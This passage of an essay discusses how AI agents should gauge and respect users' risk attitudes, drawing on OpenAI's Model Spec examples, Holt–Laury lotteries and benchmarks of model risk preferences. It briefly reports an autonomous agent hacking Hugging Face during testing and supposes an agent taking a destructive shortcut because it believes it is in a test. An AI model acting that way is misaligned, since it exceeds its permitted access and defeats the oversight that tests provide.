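Several examples in the new version concern spending. In one, reported by Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model is to arrange a business trip to London, and first proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for the task. It must then stay within both limits, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. This puts authority above best interests, as agency law does. In another, a user wants an airline to waive a $150 ticket-change fee and tells the model to use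 any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

A standing permission can also stop applying when the facts change. Clubic describes a user who lets the model pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the model should stop, because this is a common sign of fraud. The instruction's wording still covers the payment, but the user was accepting the ordinary risk of paying a known supplier. It would be unreasonable to read her permission as covering a much larger risk that she hadn't thought of.

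When the user leaves something open, the model may rely on what it knows about her. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers who once mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model can use that priority as long as it states the assumption and lets her correct it. Maya's agent could do the same by writing, "I booked the direct flight because you usually avoid connections." She could quickly correct that if it were wrong. If the agent silently adjusted its risk attitude instead, she might never learn that there was a cheaper flight.

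An agent can also be wrong to take a precaution without asking. In an OpenAI example described by thezvi, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby, and the model finds a severe peanut allergy mentioned in an old restaurant order. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. OpenAI counts it as a bad response to order without mentioning the allergy, but it also disapproves of adding the note without asking, because that passes on private information. thezvi finds the example poorly chosen, since someone with a severe peanut allergy would be unlikely to order that dish. The example still fits the earlier calculation, because asking takes a few seconds and a wrong guess could put the user in hospital.

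The revision also gives users more control over the risks an agent takes. OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, where they can override it explicitly. thezvi regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference. The change makes sense when the agent risks only the user's own money, because a capable adult may accept the risk of a non-refundable ticket. It is harder to justify when the side effects fall on other people, who haven't been asked what risks they would accept, though the Spec's other limits still apply.

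A related rule, which stays at the root level, requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent that was 99% sure it was in a test might calculate that a destructive shortcut would have good results on average. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the revision followed OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The rule belongs to what Thoma calls the required view, since it imposes the same caution on every agent, however bold its user is. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

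Anthropic has a written constitution for its Claude models. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules. The difference matters for choices like Maya's. If the agent follows a rule such as "never exceed the agreed budget", she can easily predict what it will do and an outsider can easily check whether it complied. The rule doesn't help the agent choose between two flights within the budget, where a disposition to care about what she wants might be more useful. But an agent can't learn how cautious Maya is from its own good character, any more than the brother in Thoma's example could learn how cautious his sister was from his.

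Users sometimes give an instruction that they expect to want to break. In another of the Spec's examples, a user has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask whether she wants to make an exception, and order the cake if she says yes. Clubic adds that if she wants cupcakes for her child's class, the model shouldn't ask, because the earlier instruction didn't cover them.

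This resembles the case of the mountaineer whose present fear conflicts with her former boldness, but here the later wish clearly takes priority, because the user still has capacity and can reconsider her own rule. thezvi would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making the rule considerably harder to undo. That seems right for larger gambles. A man who knows that he trades recklessly after a loss might tell his agent in the morning to refuse any trade above £1,000 until the next day, whatever he says later. If he can cancel the rule with one confirmation, it will fail when he needs it, but if he can't cancel it at all, the agent may stop him from selling in a real emergency. A delay of a few hours before he can cancel would be a reasonable compromise, provided he chose it himself and knew what it could cost him.

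## How an AI agent could learn a user's risk attitude

An agent that defers to Maya must estimate how cautious she is before it can choose between her two flights. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare four kinds of evidence: what she says about herself, what she has done before, what people like her tend to do, and how she chooses between imaginary gambles.

### What a user says and what she has done

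The easiest method is to ask. The agent could ask Maya how early she usually gets to the airport and how often she misses a flight. But people remember surprising and unpleasant trips better than ordinary ones, and many like to look sensible, so her answers may not match her habits. Clatterbuck and colleagues have more confidence in asking people how willing they are to take risks in general. Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that this question gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall risk attitude.

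Maya's old bookings are evidence that doesn't depend on her memory, and they involve the same kind of decision the agent has to make. But a booking doesn't show which other flights she considered. If she took a direct flight because the connecting one had sold out, the agent may wrongly infer that she is cautious.

Statistics about similar people give the agent a starting point when it has nothing else. In some experiments, for example, women were more cautious than men on average, though some researchers doubt that this difference holds generally. Even if it does, an agent that relies on it will treat women who like taking risks as cautious until they correct it.

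### Ten pairs of lotteries

Economists often measure risk attitudes with gambles. In a method that Holt and Laury published in 2002, a person makes ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In each choice, both lotteries have the same chance of paying their higher prize, and that chance rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

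| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average of the safer lottery | Average of the riskier lottery | Risk-neutral choice | Choice with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | safer | safer |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | safer | safer |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | riskier | safer |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | riskier | safer |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | riskier | riskier |
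| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | riskier | riskier |

A risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² chooses the safer lottery six times, and a bold person with r(p) = √p chooses it only twice. The last row tests whether people have understood the choices, since nobody should prefer a certain $2.00 to a certain $3.85.

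The list is too coarse for some decisions. If the risk function has the form r(p) = pᵏ, four safe choices mean that k is between about 0.88 and 1.16. The preferred option between Thoma's two treatments changes when k is about 1.12, so a surrogate who knew that a patient had made four safe choices still couldn't tell which treatment she would want. Five safe choices mean that k is between 1.16 and 1.57, which doesn't settle Maya's choice of flight, because that changes at 1.36. More rows would narrow the range, but people already find the list tiring, and the order of the rows may influence their choices.

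Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using gambles from the agent's own field. A travel agent could offer Maya two trips. The one with a long layover has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. The one with a short layover has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both take 15.2 hours on average, so if she cares only about the hours, her preference shows whether she is cautious or bold, but not how cautious or bold she is.

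### When the measurements disagree

Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend against relying on hypothetical gambles, because people's answers to them predict real choices poorly. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they were paid what they won than when the money was imaginary. Raising the stakes also made them more cautious, but only when the money was real. If Maya fills in a list of imaginary lotteries when she installs her agent, her answers may suggest that she is more willing to take risks than she will be when it spends her savings.

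Developers can't correct for that by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's score, because different methods rank people differently, as Holt and Laury found in a 2014 review. Maya might score as more cautious than her colleague on one test and less cautious on another. Even small changes in the task affect the results. For example, people are much more risk-averse when they sell a lottery than when they buy one.

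A good measurement in one area of life may also be a poor guide to another. Dohmen and colleagues asked people about their willingness to take risks in areas including health, money, driving and their careers, and found correlations of about 0.5 between areas. About 60% of the variation fitted a single underlying trait. These correlations are strong for this kind of research but are weak evidence about one user. Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve and Maya is bolder about travel than 84% of people. With a correlation of 0.5, there is still about a 28% chance she is more cautious than average about money. The participants also rated themselves in every area in the same survey, so some of the correlation may come from people who tend to give high or low ratings to everything.

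Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose a modest start, in which the user rates her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and the agent puts her in one of five classes. Before an international flight, someone who answers 0 or 1 would arrive six hours early, someone in the middle three hours early, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour early. The agent then adjusts to her behaviour in each field separately, so that what it learns from her flights doesn't affect how it manages her pension. This seems sensible, although arrival times also depend on how much she dislikes airports, so a cautious person who hates waiting might arrive at the same time as a bold one who enjoys airports.

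### Getting the estimate into the agent

Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss three ways to calibrate an agent. One is imitation learning, in which developers train the agent on records of the user's choices. The agent can copy those choices directly, or it can infer the goal that would explain them and apply that goal to new situations. Direct copying is little help when the user travels somewhere new. Inferring a goal helps more, but the agent may infer the wrong one. If Maya always books the 7 a.m. flight because her employer insists on it, the agent might conclude that she fears delays later in the day.

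Putting instructions in the prompt is simpler, but it works only if the user knows her own risk attitude and can describe it. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a restaurant reservation and adds "be risk averse!" She might mean a place that is sure to have a table, or one where she already knows the food. Models also tend to apply instructions too widely, so an agent told to be careful with her investments may start booking refundable tickets.

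The third approach is a learned preference model. The agent asks the user to compare pairs of options, fits a function that predicts her answers, and then looks for options that score well on that function. She doesn't have to describe her attitude, but she has to make many comparisons. The agent would learn most about where her preference switches by asking about options she finds almost equally good, but those are the pairs that people find hardest to judge. The function may also be wrong about kinds of choices she was never asked about.

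### What models choose by default

If the agent has no estimate of the user's risk attitude, its underlying language model still has to choose. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, 2026) gave nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of a larger or smaller number. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched between the gamble and the sure amount. For a gamble worth ten tokens on average, a risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 on their scale, and a lower number means more caution. The models chose for themselves, for another AI, or for a human whose preferences they had to estimate.

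| Model | Switches at, for itself | Switches at, for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |

Five of the nine models were reliably more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves, and the other four made no clear distinction. The prompt described the beneficiary only as a human, so the extra caution reflects a guess about people in general. A user who never mentions risk will therefore get a default level of caution that depends on which company's model runs her agent.

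The default also changes with the stakes. In a second test, the gambles were in dollars, with average values from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of the average to avoid the smallest gamble and 24% to avoid the largest. GPT-5.6 Sol would give up nothing to avoid the smallest and about 8% to avoid the largest. If every dollar counts equally, Sonnet's exponent k rises from about 1.3 to 1.9, enough to change its choice in a gamble like Maya's flights. But many people value their tenth million less than their first, and Mikaelson and colleagues didn't try to separate that effect from caution.

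OpenAI's full-size models have become more risk-neutral over time. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the average and follow it. In support, they found that earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when they could reason before answering, or when they saw all the sure amounts together. Claude Opus 5 is an exception among the newest models. Whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately moved its switching point by about 1.5 tokens, while the same change made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the opposite.)

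In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. Every model was risk-averse, but the strength of the aversion varied by a factor of nearly four. Their estimates imply that, given a choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% and a safer one with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, four of the models would lean towards the safer portfolio and eight towards the riskier one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which come from the same company, would lean in opposite directions.

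Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. It was risk-neutral with tokens and dollars, but risk-averse with portfolios. These results are compatible, since the studies used different tasks and gave models different opportunities to reason. They suggest that a model's risk attitude, like a person's, depends on how it's measured.

### Acting for a described person

A developer could try to replace the default by describing the user to the model. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two models that are now old, GPT-4o and o1-mini, demographic details about people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked them to predict each person's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people had made, though o1-mini's predictions were closer.

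Describing a person to a model can change how the model classifies her risk attitude without changing how it gambles for her. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025), a model invented 400 people, half of them women. A different model, Llama 3 8B, classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse, but only 24.5% of the men. Yet when it chose between gambles and sure amounts as each person, its choices for men and women were almost the same. The test used two small models, and newer ones may be more consistent. Because the people were invented, even perfect consistency would only have shown that the model applied its stereotypes to its choices as well.

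Stating the attitude outright has a stronger effect, sometimes too strong. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to you, however cautious or bold you are, because your bid affects only whether you win, not what you pay. Without such instructions, the models bid 2.67 too low on average. When researchers told them to be risk-averse, they bid 4.71 too low. A risk-seeking instruction made Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, bid 8.40 too high. So an agent that knows Maya is cautious might also act cautiously in ways that don't protect her from anything.

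Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a risk attitude instead of giving it instructions. They described the attitude with a formula that subtracts a penalty for risk from a portfolio's expected return. When the target penalty was 0.0045, the model's choices on new portfolios implied 0.00456, and when the target was a nearly risk-neutral 0.0001, they implied 0.000087. These results are close, but the researchers picked the targets themselves. A developer would first have to find Maya's number, and then decide whether one formula fits her. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) also warns that fine-tuning a separate model for each user can be expensive, and mentions a cheaper method that represents each person as a mixture of shared preferences.

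### Predicting one person's gambles

The most direct test so far comes from Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. In their experiment, 267 Americans chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Afterwards they chose between 13 new pairs. A bonus depended on one of these decisions or on an agent's choice for them, so they had a reason to take both tasks seriously. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices from different information:

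| What the model knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| nothing | 65% |
| the person's written instructions | 71% |
| the person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

People's earlier choices were more useful than their own instructions, and two well-chosen choices were enough to match the instructions. Much of the difference seems to arise because people find it hard to describe their own attitude. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a person's earlier choices, predictions from them were 73% accurate. Overall results were similar when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude.

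Still, knowing all of someone's earlier choices raised accuracy by only nine percentage points. A standard economic model with a single number for each person's caution did just as well, at 75%. The experiment used lotteries to predict other lotteries in the same session, so it doesn't show whether someone's choices in 13 lotteries would predict what she does with her pension. It therefore doesn't refute Clatterbuck and colleagues, who preferred self-reports to lottery choices.

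Participants also couldn't tell whether an agent would serve them better by using their instructions or their past choices. When one was better, only 56% picked it, which isn't reliably different from chance.

Richer data might help. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions each over four rounds so that researchers could build "digital twins", models that answer as a particular person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that basic twins built from these data were 71.7% accurate. That is about 88% of the score people get when they answer the same questions again, which implies that people themselves score about 82%. These figures cover repeated behavioural-economics experiments and a pricing survey, not risky choices alone. The interview-based simulations that defenders of medical preference predictors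 cite did worse on economic games than on survey questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives their score on the games as 0.66, relative to people's own consistency.

A twin may also predict accurately without having learned much about its person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models had a low average error on personality questionnaires because they stayed close to the answers people generally give. For risk, a twin should beat the 65% that Claude reached without knowing anything about the person. A developer should also check the twin's accuracy separately for unusually bold and unusually timid people, because the average answer fits them worst.

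### How wrong the agent can be

An agent that is right 74% of the time could be harmless or dangerous, depending on how bad its mistakes are for the user. Given people's past choices, Claude was right on 99% of Ellis and Huang's easy pairs, where one option was plainly better or had a much higher average, but on only 69% or 70% of the others. Mistakes can matter even when the averages are equal, as they are for the two trips with different layovers. If Maya's risk function is p², giving her the short layover is as bad for her as adding 2.4 hours to her journey. If it is √p, giving her the long layover is as bad as adding 2.3 hours. She would be indifferent only if she were risk-neutral. Developers should therefore test agents by mismatch cost as well as by the share of choices they get right.

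It also matters who would choose if the agent didn't. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating to someone with a different attitude to risk can leave a person better off. If Maya's risk function is p², the connecting flight to Lisbon is worth £17 less to her than the direct one. An agent that wrongly booked the connecting flight on one trip in four would cost her about £4 a trip on average, and she might pay that to avoid comparing flights herself. She would be unwise to accept the same error rate for her pension, because she has only one and a mistake might take years to show.

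A small trial may not show how a model will handle risk at higher stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model with a small sum before giving it the whole portfolio. The model may become more cautious as the amounts grow, so the manager could miss out on millions in gains even though the trial went well. A developer could first test the model on hypothetical gambles at full stakes, but its answers might not match what it does with real money.

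### A habit the user regrets

Suppose Maya has bought refundable tickets for her last 20 trips, at an extra cost of £600, and never cancelled one. She may think the peace of mind was worth it, or she may be annoyed with herself every time and wish she could stop. Her bookings are the same in both cases, so an agent that learns only from bookings will make the same prediction. Another 20 bookings wouldn't show which case is true, because the two differ only in her opinion of the habit. An agent that infers a goal from her behaviour is particularly likely to go wrong, since it looks for a goal that makes the habit sensible.

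Some behaviour suggests regret, but it can be ambiguous. A man who deletes his betting app every Monday and reinstalls it every Friday may be trying to quit, or he may enjoy betting at weekends and want to concentrate at work during the week. An observer can only guess which, so the safest way to find out is to ask him.

Accuracy tests don't reward an agent for finding out what a person truly prefers, just as they don't reward a medical preference predictor for setting aside a patient's fear of needles. Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person chose next. They acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and her choices diverge. When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. Maya's agent would likewise follow either her instructions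 or her past choices, and she wouldn't know that it had chosen between them.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish users' deep preferences, which would best satisfy their values, from what users say they want and what they choose. They set deep preferences aside as the hardest to discover, and suggest that developers handle any conflict with limits that don't depend on the user's input. Such limits may be right for a compulsive gambler, but they are heavy-handed for someone who buys too many refundable tickets. The agent could tell Maya that she has paid £600 extra for refundable tickets without ever claiming a refund, and that she would have got her fare back if she had cancelled. It should mention both, because giving only the cost would push her towards saying she regrets buying them.

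Until she answers, the agent should probably keep buying refundable tickets, since she has never rejected the habit. If she regrets it, the agent still has to find out what she wants instead. She might want refundable tickets only for expensive trips, or never again, and she can choose between those rules more easily than she can say how cautious she wants to be.
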